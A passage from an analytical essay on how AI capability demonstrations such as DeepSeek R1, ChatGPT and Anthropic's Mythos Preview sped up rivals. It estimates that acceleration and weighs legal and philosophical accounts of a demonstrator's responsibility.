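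DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because the web pages collected to train it contained many answers written by those models. DeepSeek says it did not add such answers on purpose, but this is its own account, and it has an obvious interest in the matter. In any case, the answers on those pages could not have included o1's raw reasoning, because OpenAI never showed it to users.

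### The DeepSeek shock

American investors reacted more strongly to R1 than anyone had to o1. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, lost 17 per cent of its market value in one day, and American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in total, according to Alice Han's essay *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* in Engelsberg Ideas. Shares in energy companies fell too, because investors had expected AI to need enormous amounts of electricity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment".

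OpenAI had already shown that a reasoning model was feasible, so investors must have been reacting to something else. Han names the fear that China had caught up. R1 was also cheap to use, and she calculates that o1 cost 27 times as much for the same amount of text. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. If good models were that cheap, American companies might need fewer chips and power stations than their shareholders had assumed.

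The clearest response among developers was to use DeepSeek R1. By September 2025 they had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, making it the most popular model of its kind there.

It is harder to find an official American response that R1 caused. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had called for an AI effort like the Manhattan Project in November 2024, two months before R1. In his first week in office, in January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. A project of that size takes more than a few days to arrange, so R1 can have affected little more than its reception. Han also expected the administration to tighten its controls on chip exports, but this was a forecast, and the government had been adding to those controls for years.

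Han thought the alarm was overdone. R1 had beaten o1 on several benchmarks, but she cited private tests in which it did worse on practical tasks, and DeepSeek's servers had failed under the demand. She also argued that cheaper models would increase the total demand for computing. The economist William Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Her benchmark point is plausible, since a model can do well on examinations and badly at office work, but she gives no details of the private tests. The Jevons argument applies only if demand grows by more than the cost falls.

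Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, found that the alarm persisted more than a year and a half later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September 2026 for slower development. In an essay written afterward, Qian reported that several people in Washington had told her the United States needed stricter export controls and measures against distillation before it could slow down. None of them could tell her how large a lead would be enough. She thinks many Americans are "still living in the DeepSeek shock", although evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models behind. If she is right, Americans misjudged R1 much as they had misjudged Sputnik.

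Han suggests that the true Sputnik moment was AlphaGo's victory in 2016, and that companies like DeepSeek grew out of the fear it caused in China. Her own account of DeepSeek gives little support to this idea, because she describes a private company whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, began by using AI to trade shares.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, which would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay. Paulo Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough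 Invite-Only* (2026) called the limited release a departure from how companies had previously released their leading models.

Anthropic generated two months' worth of headlines about Mythos Preview, a model that few people could try. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Maintainers had already fixed these two, so Anthropic could describe them without helping attackers.

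For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a longer text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can check that it produces the same code. The company could therefore prove later what it had known in April. Until then, the hashes would reveal almost nothing except that such flaws can be found.

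Anthropic gave one hint about method when it attributed the model's skill at finding flaws to its general ability in programming and reasoning. A competitor could conclude that it would probably reach the same capability by improving its models in the ordinary way, without a special cybersecurity programme. Anthropic seems to have expected this. It warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and gave that as the reason for letting defenders start early.

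### How people in China took the announcement

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, though many Chinese programmers use them. Chinese technology writers mostly believed the company's claims, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions. A writer for GeekPark defended the restricted release as a bet that publicity would push people to strengthen their defences while secrecy kept the capability from people who would misuse it.

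Others saw a commercial threat. An article from Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, argued that laboratories with weaker models had come to depend on the leading companies selling their best models to everyone. If those companies stopped, it said, their followers could no longer distil the best models and would struggle even to learn how those models solved problems. The technology account Cyber Zen Heart pointed out that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model, "but it's telling you exactly how strong that model is".

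Catherine Thorbecke reports in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that some in China called the announcement a "reverse DeepSeek" moment. R1 had persuaded many Americans that China had caught up with them, and Mythos reminded Chinese observers that it had not. The label is about China's position relative to the US, not about whether much stronger models were possible, which Chinese developers had other reasons to believe. In March, before the announcement, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's models, told a conference in Beijing that "self-evolution", AI that improves itself, would be the main trend of the coming year and that there was already a practical path to it. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*, quotes her in an article on how Chinese developers were trying to close the gap after Mythos, but their work on self-evolution had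 evidently begun earlier.

The reaction of Chinese officials is less well documented. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that they feared the United States could turn the model into an offensive cyber weapon. Chinese regulators were also considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report of 7 July cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. This suggests that the government wanted to do more than catch up, since such limits would reduce the revenue and influence that Chinese companies gain from foreign users.

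### Washington's order and the market it opened

Anthropic's restricted release lasted nine weeks. On 9 June the company opened Mythos to the public with safeguards, along with a weaker model called Fable. Later that month the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including some of its own staff, from both models. Anthropic then disabled access to both. Some outlets reported that the government feared Chinese users would get hold of the models. Anthropic and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, mentioned only jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards.

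The American government was responding to what Mythos could do. It had been discussing the model with Anthropic since before the April announcement, and ChinaTalk describes the outcome as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models". Anthropic had argued in April that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, but its demonstration led its own government to restrict the model. Most accounts of AI races leave out this kind of response because they assume that a frightened government will always build faster.

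The Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, responded to the order by announcing that it would launch its most advanced model yet and make it open source. Its co-founder Jie Tang called the loss of access to American models "deeply regrettable" and set the launch for 5:21, apparently because Anthropic had said it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Zhipu's shares rose sharply. An open model appealed to customers because nobody could switch it off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries would be wrong not to diversify.

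In late June two more companies offered substitutes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that 360 Security of Beijing was promoting Tulongfeng, a tool for finding software flaws that the company said rivalled Mythos. Sakana AI of Tokyo offered Fugu, which coordinates several existing models to match Fable's benchmark results. Sakana had not trained its own frontier model, so Fugu is not evidence that anyone had learned to build another Mythos.

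The two kinds of response differ in whether they would still make sense if anyone in the world could have bought Mythos. Chinese officials would still have worried about cyberattacks, and Chinese laboratories would still have wanted to catch up. But Zhipu could not have advertised its reliability in the same way, and Fugu would have had no gap in the market to fill. Zhipu must also have trained most of its model before the order, so the order could only have affected how and when the company sold it.

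### Whether anyone has matched Mythos

Also in June, Tang told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. In July, ChinaTalk wrote that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, showed that China was "getting close". As of early October 2026, Tang's deadline is almost three months away, and the public evidence does not show that any Chinese developer has matched Mythos.

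The best evidence concerns general ability. Qian cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and on which China is "nowhere close to catching up". Thorbecke also wrote in June that the gap had widened during the year. A general index could miss a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. 360 claims to have such a model, but it made the claim while selling the product.

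On 6 October, Anthropic announced three levels of access for security professionals, which include a newer model, Mythos 5.1. It is moving the Glasswing members to one of these levels. A Chinese developer could therefore match the April model by December, as Tang forecast, and still be behind Anthropic.

DeepSeek took four months to match o1 in mathematics, but six months after Anthropic announced Mythos, no model has been proven to match it. Withholding Mythos, which Anthropic sold briefly in June, may have caused the longer gap, but there are other explanations. R1 matched o1 on selected benchmarks, while Tang's forecast seems to concern a whole model. Qian also points out that Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips and are always some months behind on general measures, so a six-month gap would be normal even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone from the start.

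There is firmer evidence that access to a model's output is valuable. DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model solved 47 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6 per cent after distillation from R1 without reinforcement learning. OpenAI prevented competitors from training on o1's reasoning by hiding it, and in April Anthropic prevented nearly everyone from training on Mythos's output by withholding the model. In DeepSeek's comparison, a small model learned from a much larger one, so a laboratory already near the frontier may benefit less.

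Withholding a system also keeps it from people who would misuse it. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9 per cent of harmful requests that used jailbreaks. A separate filter cut this to 4.3 per cent, but people who run the published model on their own machines can leave the filter out. DeepSeek cannot recall copies of R1, whereas Anthropic could disable access to Mythos soon after receiving an order.

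None of this kept rivals from learning of the capability. DeepSeek could see from OpenAI's graphs that reinforcement learning worked at scale, and every laboratory in China could learn from Anthropic how strong Mythos was and that general progress had produced it. Secrecy may have raised the competitive pressure on the Chinese government. Its officials knew that dozens of organisations, most of the named ones American, were already testing Mythos and using it to repair their systems, but they could not do so themselves.

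## How much sooner the rival acted

Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March 2023, sixteen weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That interval measures how quickly Google reacted. Counterfactual acceleration is a different measure: how much sooner a rival acted than it would have without the demonstration. If Google would otherwise have waited until 21 July 2023, the acceleration was four months.

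Any figure for how much sooner Google acted is an estimate, because nobody can observe when it would otherwise have acted. The estimate depends on which of Google's actions it covers. ChatGPT may have brought Bard's release forward by several months while hardly changing the pace of Google's research. The estimate also depends on which events the comparison leaves out. Someone judging the decision to release ChatGPT on 30 November should leave out only that release, and assume OpenAI could still have released something similar in the spring. Leaving out OpenAI altogether would also remove GPT-3 and years of published research, which would make the estimate much larger.

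The acceleration is zero if the rival would have acted on the same day without the demonstration. It is negative if the demonstration made the rival wait, or give up because second place was worth too little.

### Weak evidence and better evidence

A response that comes after a demonstration was not necessarily caused by it, though people often infer that it was. Newsweek (2019) relayed Kai-Fu Lee's view that Ke Jie's defeat had galvanised China's technology community, and supported it with figures for the investment that followed. One of these was the $4.5 billion that private investors had put into AI in the five years ending in 2017, but Ke lost in May 2017, more than four years into that period. Even later investment proves little if spending was already rising, because spending would have been higher after any date.

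Testimony is not much better. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that the Go defeats had led China to a Sputnik moment, but it credited The New York Times, so it is not independent testimony. Even an official who truthfully reports that a demonstration startled her has no experience of what she would have done without it. Pichai explained his excitement about ChatGPT by saying "I knew the window had shifted", according to The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously*. That helps explain why he moved when he did, but not when he would have moved otherwise.

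A plan the rival wrote before the demonstration is more useful, because it records what the rival meant to do without it. Plans are often delayed, so any estimate based on one should allow for that, including an estimate based on the LaMDA release that Lemoine said Google had planned. Abrupt changes in budgets or staffing are also good evidence, since moving people off other work takes more commitment than making a speech. They are the strongest evidence when they break with an existing trend, as Google's reassignments in December 2022 appear to have done.

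A comparison with rivals who did not see the demonstration would be better still, but news of ChatGPT reached every large technology company within days, so researchers can only compare rivals who were more exposed with rivals who were less exposed. The United States and Canada, where few people play Go, both published national AI documents before China did, which suggests that governments were developing AI strategies without being prompted by a Go champion's defeat. *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, uses data on AI patents and policies in 42 countries to study how the policies affected innovation. Researchers could use such data to check whether the countries that paid the most attention to AlphaGo adopted their policies unusually early.

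The last step is to look for other triggers in the same weeks. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, reported that Pichai had promised investors new AI products "very soon" the week before he announced Bard. Microsoft's new Bing was also due the day after the Bard announcement. The exact date of that announcement is therefore weak evidence of ChatGPT's influence, although the general hurry is hard to explain without ChatGPT.

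### Waiting for the next demonstration

If a rival acts only after someone demonstrates a capability, and takes the same time to respond whoever does it, then a demonstration makes the rival act sooner by however long another developer would have taken to give an equally convincing one. If another developer has a 10 per cent chance of doing so each month, the expected wait is 1/0.10, or 10 months. At 25 per cent it is 4 months.

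The rival might also have started unprompted, say with a 5 per cent chance each month. If the two chances are independent, the probability that neither event happens in a given month is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the probability that at least one happens is 0.145. The expected acceleration therefore falls from 10 months to 1/0.145, or about 6.9 months. The table shows the result in months for several combinations of the two chances.

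| Monthly chance of another demonstration | Rival never starts unprompted | Rival starts unprompted at 5% a month | Rival starts unprompted at 15% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 14.5 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 25% | 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

The spread around these averages is wide. When the average is 6.9 months, the acceleration has a slightly better than even chance of being five months or less, and about a 15 per cent chance of being more than a year.

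A constant monthly chance of another demonstration is also unrealistic, because methods spread and computing gets cheaper. If the chance is 10 per cent a month for six months and 25 per cent a month after that, the expected wait is 6.8 months, compared with 10 months if it stayed at 10 per cent, even if the rival would never start without a demonstration. Estimates of how much sooner the rival acted will therefore tend to be too high if they are based on how rare the capability was on the day of the demonstration.

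### Estimates for AlphaGo

AlphaGo was hard to replace as a demonstration, since people had expected such a victory to take another decade. If the chance of someone else beating a champion was 2 per cent a month, and the Chinese government would have acted only after such a match, AlphaGo advanced the government's national plan by about four years. But the Chinese Academy of Engineering had approved its AI study before DeepMind announced anything, so the government was quite likely to act unprompted. If the chance of that was 15 per cent a month, the estimate falls to six months. The estimate depends mostly on how likely the government was to act unprompted, so the academy's study matters more than the anonymous professors' recollections.

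Another estimate, based on the dates, is that AlphaGo brought the plan forward by zero to six months. The plan appeared about ten and a half months after the academy convened its experts in September 2016. Without AlphaGo, the academy's supporters and the White House reports might still have persuaded the science ministry to commission a strategy by February 2017. If they had, and the drafting had taken as long, the plan would have come out around the end of 2017, five or six months later than it did. If the study was moving at its ordinary pace, the match made no difference to the date.

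The range is too narrow if AlphaGo was also the reason the government made AI a megaproject that February, because the ministry might have waited longer without AlphaGo. The State Council's plan, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), gives some support to the assumption that AlphaGo was not the reason. Its opening attributes AI's progress to the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks, brain science and economic demand, all of which China would have had without a Go match.

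### Estimates for ChatGPT

ChatGPT had many more possible substitutes. These chatbots and models existed or were close to release in late 2022:

| Developer and system | Position in late 2022 | What kept it from being a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Google, LaMDA | Restricted version in an app since August | Executives would not approve an open release |
| Anthropic, Claude | Built but not public | Anthropic had chosen to hold it back |
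| Character, role-playing chatbots | Public | It offered invented characters more than general help |
| Meta, Blenderbot | Public since August | People found it dull |
| Microsoft, Bing chatbot | In development with OpenAI's technology | Not finished |
| OpenAI, text-davinci-003 | On sale to developers a few days before ChatGPT | No free, simple chat page for the public |

How close these substitutes were to ChatGPT depends on what made it succeed. Some people credit its free and simple web page, which any of these companies could have copied in weeks. Others credit OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on human ratings. If they are right, there were fewer real substitutes, because LaMDA did not use RLHF and the Bing chatbot apparently did not either.

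It seems reasonable to assume that, without ChatGPT, each month would have brought a 10 to 25 per cent chance of another such demonstration and a 5 per cent chance of Google acting unprompted, given how often it had refused. On those assumptions, ChatGPT brought Google's public chatbot forward by about three and a half to seven months. If OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, released in March 2023, would certainly have had the same effect by the fourth month, the expected acceleration falls to about two and a half to three and a quarter months.

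Pichai's own estimate of "a few months" is hard to use because it is unclear whether he was counting from ChatGPT's launch or Bard's release. If he meant three or four months from ChatGPT's launch, Google would have released a chatbot at about the time it opened Bard anyway, and ChatGPT made no difference to the timing. That is hard to believe, since Google had just declared a code red. If he was counting from Bard's release, his estimate falls within the range above.

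### Christiano's estimate and the replies

Releasing one company's chatbot some months earlier does not necessarily advance AI as a whole by as much. Google was already training large models before ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, tried to estimate the effect on AI as a whole in January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT launched.

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) mainly defends Christiano's own work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. In a footnote, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". In the comments, he estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, would arrive one to four weeks later. He said he had not thought about it much.

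Christiano was replying to a commenter who estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that total AI investment for 2023 was $200 to $500 billion. The increase was therefore 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this by the time of GPT-4 at the latest. So he preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

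The commenter's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He argued that much of the new money would go directly into AGI research, which made each dollar three to five times as important as other AI spending. That multiplier alone raises Christiano's estimate from one or two weeks to between three and ten. The commenter also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies. He worried most about the number of competitors, because he thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the specialist laboratories and better able to obstruct regulation. Someone else replied that large companies often welcome regulation, since they can afford to comply and their smaller competitors can't.

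They also disagreed about how to divide up the credit. Christiano objected that if ChatGPT, the transformer, OpenAI's existence and Google's past decisions were all credited this generously, their effects would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. Another participant replied that if two founders would each have achieved nothing alone, each has a counterfactual effect equal to the whole company. The reply is correct, and Christiano had himself conceded the related point that effect sizes, unlike variances, need not add up to 100 per cent. An implausible sum therefore does not prove that the estimate for ChatGPT was too high.

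In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) wrote that Christiano was "only partially facing up to" how much his work would hasten dangerous AI. Nielsen thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like Microsoft's Tay, newspapers would still be mentioning AI only briefly on their inside pages. He was probably right that a chatbot like Tay would have failed, but he didn't estimate how soon someone would have released a better-behaved one.

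These figures are all guesses, made before anyone could know how much money would follow. Christiano was judging the effects of his own research, and his main critic had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. The critic soon raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users. Even so, all the estimates, from one week to sixteen, are short for a product so widely credited with starting a race.

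### Causes that made little difference

Under the but-for test, the law's traditional test of causation, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, a demonstrator who sped up a rival's programme by only a few weeks did not cause it, because it would have happened anyway. But according to *The structural model interpretation of the NESS test* (2004), while the test generally agrees with common intuitions, it gives strange results in cases of overdetermination, where several causes were each enough to bring about the same result.

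Gluckstein's *Causation on trial*, an article from a law firm, gives the example of two fires that merge, each big enough to cause the whole loss. Under the but-for test, neither fire caused the loss, because the other would have caused all of it anyway.

According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a solution in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J. L. Mackie. Under his NESS test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The first fire, the dry timber and the wind were together enough to burn down the house, even without the second fire. The timber and the wind alone would not have been enough, so the first fire was a cause. The same reasoning shows that the second fire was a cause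 too.

China's plan may be a case of this kind. The academy's study, an ambitious ministry and officials' alarm at AlphaGo could have been enough to produce the plan without the White House reports. If the study and the ministry would not have been enough without that alarm, AlphaGo was a cause, even if the reports would have led to the same plan in the same month.

ChatGPT is different, because most of its substitutes had not yet affected Google. Anthropic had not yet released Claude, so it could not have frightened Google's managers. A contributor to a legal mailing list in the ODG archive writes that an alternative like this is not a cause, even though it prevents the but-for test from working. ChatGPT therefore helped cause Google's code red, whether or not Claude would have caused one the following spring.

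Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars thought Wright's NESS test improved on Hart and Honoré's account. But the test counts a great many things as causes. Google's own transformer paper was also a necessary part of the set of conditions that produced Google's code red, and so was the existence of the web. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warned that American courts using the related idea of causal sets could hold people liable for acts that were neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. The NESS test can show that OpenAI contributed to what Google did, but not how much the contribution mattered or whether it was wrong.

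### When a few months matter

One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it could have done no good. "Doing things sooner matters a lot," Christiano replied, adding that speeding things up is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. Timing matters for harm too. If safety researchers need to finish their work before someone builds a dangerous system, a few months can decide the outcome.

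Suppose researchers can start on a safety problem only when models reach a certain level of capability, and developers will build a dangerous system 24 months later. If the work is equally likely to take any length of time from 12 to 36 months, researchers have a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time. Each month that competition removes from the 24 lowers that chance by about 4 percentage points. If all the lost time came out of this period, Christiano's upper figure of four weeks would lower it by nearly 4 points, and his critic's sixteen weeks by about 15.

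A demonstration might not reduce the time researchers have. If it brings forward both the models they need and the dangerous system, they still have 24 months. Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen when systems were close to being dangerous, and he thought little of that work was happening in 2018, so he believed losing a week then did little harm. He also argued that holding AI back creates an overhang, in which people underestimate the technology for longer and then spend faster to catch up. A commenter replied that it would be better if people decided not to rush at that point either.

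An early acceleration could still shorten the later period by drawing in more competitors. If ChatGPT brought AGI forward by only a week but left Google and Microsoft less willing to slow down near the end, safety researchers could lose far more than a week.

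## Whether showing a result makes one responsible for what a rival builds

By the NESS test, ChatGPT was a cause of Google's code red even if another chatbot would have alarmed Google a few months later. OpenAI therefore has some causal responsibility for what Google did next. Moral responsibility is a further question, because Google's managers made their own decisions. A demonstrator can build a defence on that fact:

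1. Whoever only makes a truth known is not responsible for what free and informed people do with it.
2. A capability demonstration only makes a truth known.
3. Therefore the demonstrator is not responsible for the system that a rival goes on to build.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The defence matters only if the rival's system, or the rush to build it, does some harm. It also covers only what the rival does, so OpenAI would have to answer for ChatGPT's mistakes whatever happened at Google.

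Premise 1 is attractive because so much ordinary work depends on it. A mapmaker, for example, is not responsible for what armies do with her maps. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg 2023) cites Hywel Lewis, who went further in 1948 and held that nobody can be morally responsible for what someone else does. Blomberg suspects that Lewis doubted whether people are responsible for any outcomes, as opposed to their own choices. If so, his view would help a demonstrator little, because it would also excuse the rival for whatever its system did once it was running, and the demonstrator would still be responsible for choosing to demonstrate.

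### Reasons, means and feasibility

In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a government may not justify restricting speech by citing harm that came about merely because a speaker led people to believe some act was worth doing. Those people weighed the reasons and acted on their own judgement, which in his view supersedes the speaker's contribution.

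Scanlon did not extend this protection to all speech. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he distinguished expression that moves people "by pointing out what they take to be good reasons for action" from expression that leads to action in other ways, such as by giving people the means. He imagined an inventor who finds a way for anyone to make nerve gas in a kitchen. A government could stop the inventor from handing out the recipe, because the recipe persuades nobody and only equips people who already want to kill.

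Feasibility information changes a rival's belief about whether it can achieve something it might want. It fits neither description neatly, because it doesn't explain how to achieve the result or supply a new goal. A company that had no wish for a chatbot would not want one just because it heard that chatbots work. In the earlier investment example, the change in belief alone could lead a rival to invest, although the project cost as much as before.

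Read literally, Scanlon's principle protects the demonstrator, because the rival has merely come to believe that a project is worth attempting. But his reason for the principle, that a person's own judgement supersedes the contribution of whoever influenced it, is less convincing in this case. Suppose a man has decided to rob a bank, and a friend who knows this tells him that the guard is away on Tuesdays. The friend has supplied only a true fact, but because the man had already made his judgement, the friend has helped with the robbery much as if he had lent a crowbar.

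Showing that a capability is possible is like giving a means to a rival that already wanted the capability and only doubted that it could get it. DeepSeek may have been in this position when OpenAI published its two graphs of o1's accuracy. For a minister who has never thought about AI, the same news is more like a reason, since he still has to decide whether his country should want the capability.

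Scanlon's principle could not establish premise 1 anyway, because it concerns the powers of governments. A person can have a right to say something and still deserve blame for saying it. For example, someone who tells a violent man where his former wife now lives may break no law but still deserve blame.

### Inducing an act and providing an opportunity

Hart and Honoré offer more direct support in *Causation in the Law*, because they were writing about responsibility for harm. They held that the "free, deliberate, and informed" act of a second person, who means to exploit a situation the first person created, normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. The legal scholar Glanville Williams called this reasoning the autonomy doctrine. According to du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, the House of Lords relied on all three writers when it held that a man who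 supplied heroin had not caused the death of the user who injected it, because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision.

The supplier had provided the means, the drug itself. By the same reasoning, Scanlon's inventor would not have caused the deaths if his readers freely chose to make the gas. Hart and Honoré's rule protects both a demonstrator who publishes a full method and one who only shows a result. Anyone who thinks the inventor is plainly to blame for those deaths has a reason to doubt that the rule settles moral responsibility.

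Hart and Honoré also distinguished inducing someone to act from providing an opportunity. When one person induces another, the second understands what the first has said or done, takes it as part of his reason for acting, and forms his intention only afterwards. Usually the first person also intends him to act. They would say that an instigator caused a crime only if he used threats, lies or authority. Someone who provides an opportunity leaves a situation that another person exploits, but he may still be liable if he had a duty to guard against that. In 1948 an English court made a decorator compensate a householder because he had gone out and left the house unlocked, and a thief had walked in.

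By these standards, DeepMind did not induce the Chinese Academy of Engineering to study AI, since the academy had approved its study before it could have heard of AlphaGo's first victory. DeepMind may have influenced officials who took up the subject later, but it used no threats, lies or authority. It also had no recognised duty, like the decorator's, to prevent others from following it.

Inducing someone to act is hard to distinguish from giving them an opportunity to act. Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, a study of people who provoke attacks and then claim self-defence, compares such cases with police entrapment. Police who leave a wallet on a bench give a passer-by both an opportunity to steal and a reason to steal that he did not have before. Ferzan doubts that anyone can draw a principled causal line between inducing an act and providing an opportunity for it. Similarly, a demonstration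 that shows a rival an opening in the market also gives it a reason to enter.

Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that recent psychology experiments support Hart and Honoré's view that free choice is important in how people ordinarily decide what caused an event. But how people pick out causes need not match how they should assign blame, and judges have not followed the rule consistently.

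Du Bois-Pedain discusses a gunman who used a hostage as a shield. A police officer fired back and killed the hostage. The officer acted voluntarily, and carelessly enough for a civil court to find negligence, yet the criminal court still treated the gunman as having caused the death. She argues that the law treats a heroin supplier differently because he put no pressure on the user, whereas some other defendants forced people to react one way or another. Causation in law may therefore depend on whether the defendant put pressure on the last person to act, as well as on whether that person acted freely.

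### Causing a free choice

In "Causing Voluntary Actions" (1966), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a voluntary act need not interrupt a chain of causes, so one person can cause another to act voluntarily. He thought that how predictable the second person's act was matters more than whether it was voluntary. Ordinary requests support his view. When a tourist asks a stranger for directions, her question causes him to answer, and he answers freely.

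Blomberg makes a similar argument about blame. He imagines a man who wants an enemy dead. In one version, the man shoots at the enemy, knowing that the shot has an 80 per cent chance of killing him. In the other, he truthfully tells a dangerous acquaintance that the enemy murdered the acquaintance's lover, knowing that this gives an 80 per cent chance that the acquaintance will kill the enemy. The acquaintance could resist the desire for revenge but chooses to act on it. Blomberg argues that the man is equally to blame for the killing in both versions, because he has the same aim, foresees the same result and brings it about as he planned.

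If Blomberg is right, premise 1 is false as it stands. The man only revealed a truth, and the killer was free and informed. Blomberg strengthens the case with a version in which the man fabricates evidence against the enemy. Most people would then hold him responsible for the killing, but he could have predicted the effect of the truth just as well as the effect of the lie.

Some philosophers object that an agent controls a gun far more reliably than a person, since a would-be killer may well go home if he sees a police car outside the victim's house. Blomberg replies that a murderer who used an extremely complicated and delicate machine would still be responsible if he knew it would work. In his view, reliability matters mainly because it makes results easier to foresee. That reply helps a demonstrator whose influence passed through many people. AlphaGo could affect China's national plan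 only through an academy, a ministry and the State Council, and hardly anyone could have predicted the result.

Blomberg's example also includes an intention to kill, and few people think OpenAI or DeepMind wanted a rival to do harm. He finds it plausible that someone who acts recklessly or negligently can share responsibility for another's free wrongdoing, though with less than full blame. A defender could therefore amend premise 1 so that someone who only makes a truth known is not responsible unless they intended the harm or took an unjustified risk of it. The amended premise seems right, but it no longer clears every demonstrator, because each would have to show what it intended and what risks it took.

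Even a demonstrator who took an unjustified risk might not be responsible for how a rival responds. Drawing on a UK Supreme Court decision, Du Bois-Pedain adds that defendants are responsible only for the kind of harm that the rule they broke was meant to prevent. Suppose OpenAI was wrong to release ChatGPT because the chatbot invented facts. That fault would not make OpenAI responsible for Google's haste, which is a different kind of harm from users believing false answers. A critic would have to argue that the release was wrong because it risked starting a race.

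### Informing, enabling and pressing

Premise 2 is an easier target, because demonstrators can do more to a rival than tell it something true.

Suppose a climber reaches the top of a mountain that everyone thought impossible to climb. She publishes no route and leaves no ropes behind. Other climbers learn that it can be climbed, and some of them try. She has informed them, meaning that she changed what they believe. If they stay at home, they are no worse off than before.

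Suppose a locksmith opens a well-known make of safe in a public square to show that it is weak. If a cloth covers his hands, the crowd learns only that the safe is vulnerable, and he too has merely informed them. If they can see his tools and how he uses them, he has also enabled them, because he has made the job easier. A burglar may gain something even when the cloth is in place, since he now knows which safe to try. Scanlon's recipe is a clear case of enabling, and feasibility information comes close to it when the audience is skilled and already has a motive.

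A shop owner who begins to open on Sundays presses her competitor, which means that she makes it more costly for him to carry on as before. She doesn't show him anything new, because he already knew that shops could open on Sundays and how to do it. Suppose each of two shops makes 100 a week, Sunday opening costs 10 in wages, and a shop that opens alone takes 20 from the other without bringing any new money into the town. The first shop to open makes 110 and the other falls to 80. If the other then opens as well, it recovers the 20, pays the 10 and makes 90, and the first shop also falls to 90. Both owners are worse off than when they started, and their staff have lost their Sundays off.

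One way to tell the three cases apart is to imagine that the rival had received a letter it fully believed instead of seeing the demonstration. A letter saying that the mountain is climbable would have had much the same effect as the climb. A letter with drawings of the lock would have helped a burglar as much as the locksmith's demonstration did. But a letter saying that shops can open on Sundays would have changed nothing, because the competitor was responding to losing customers.

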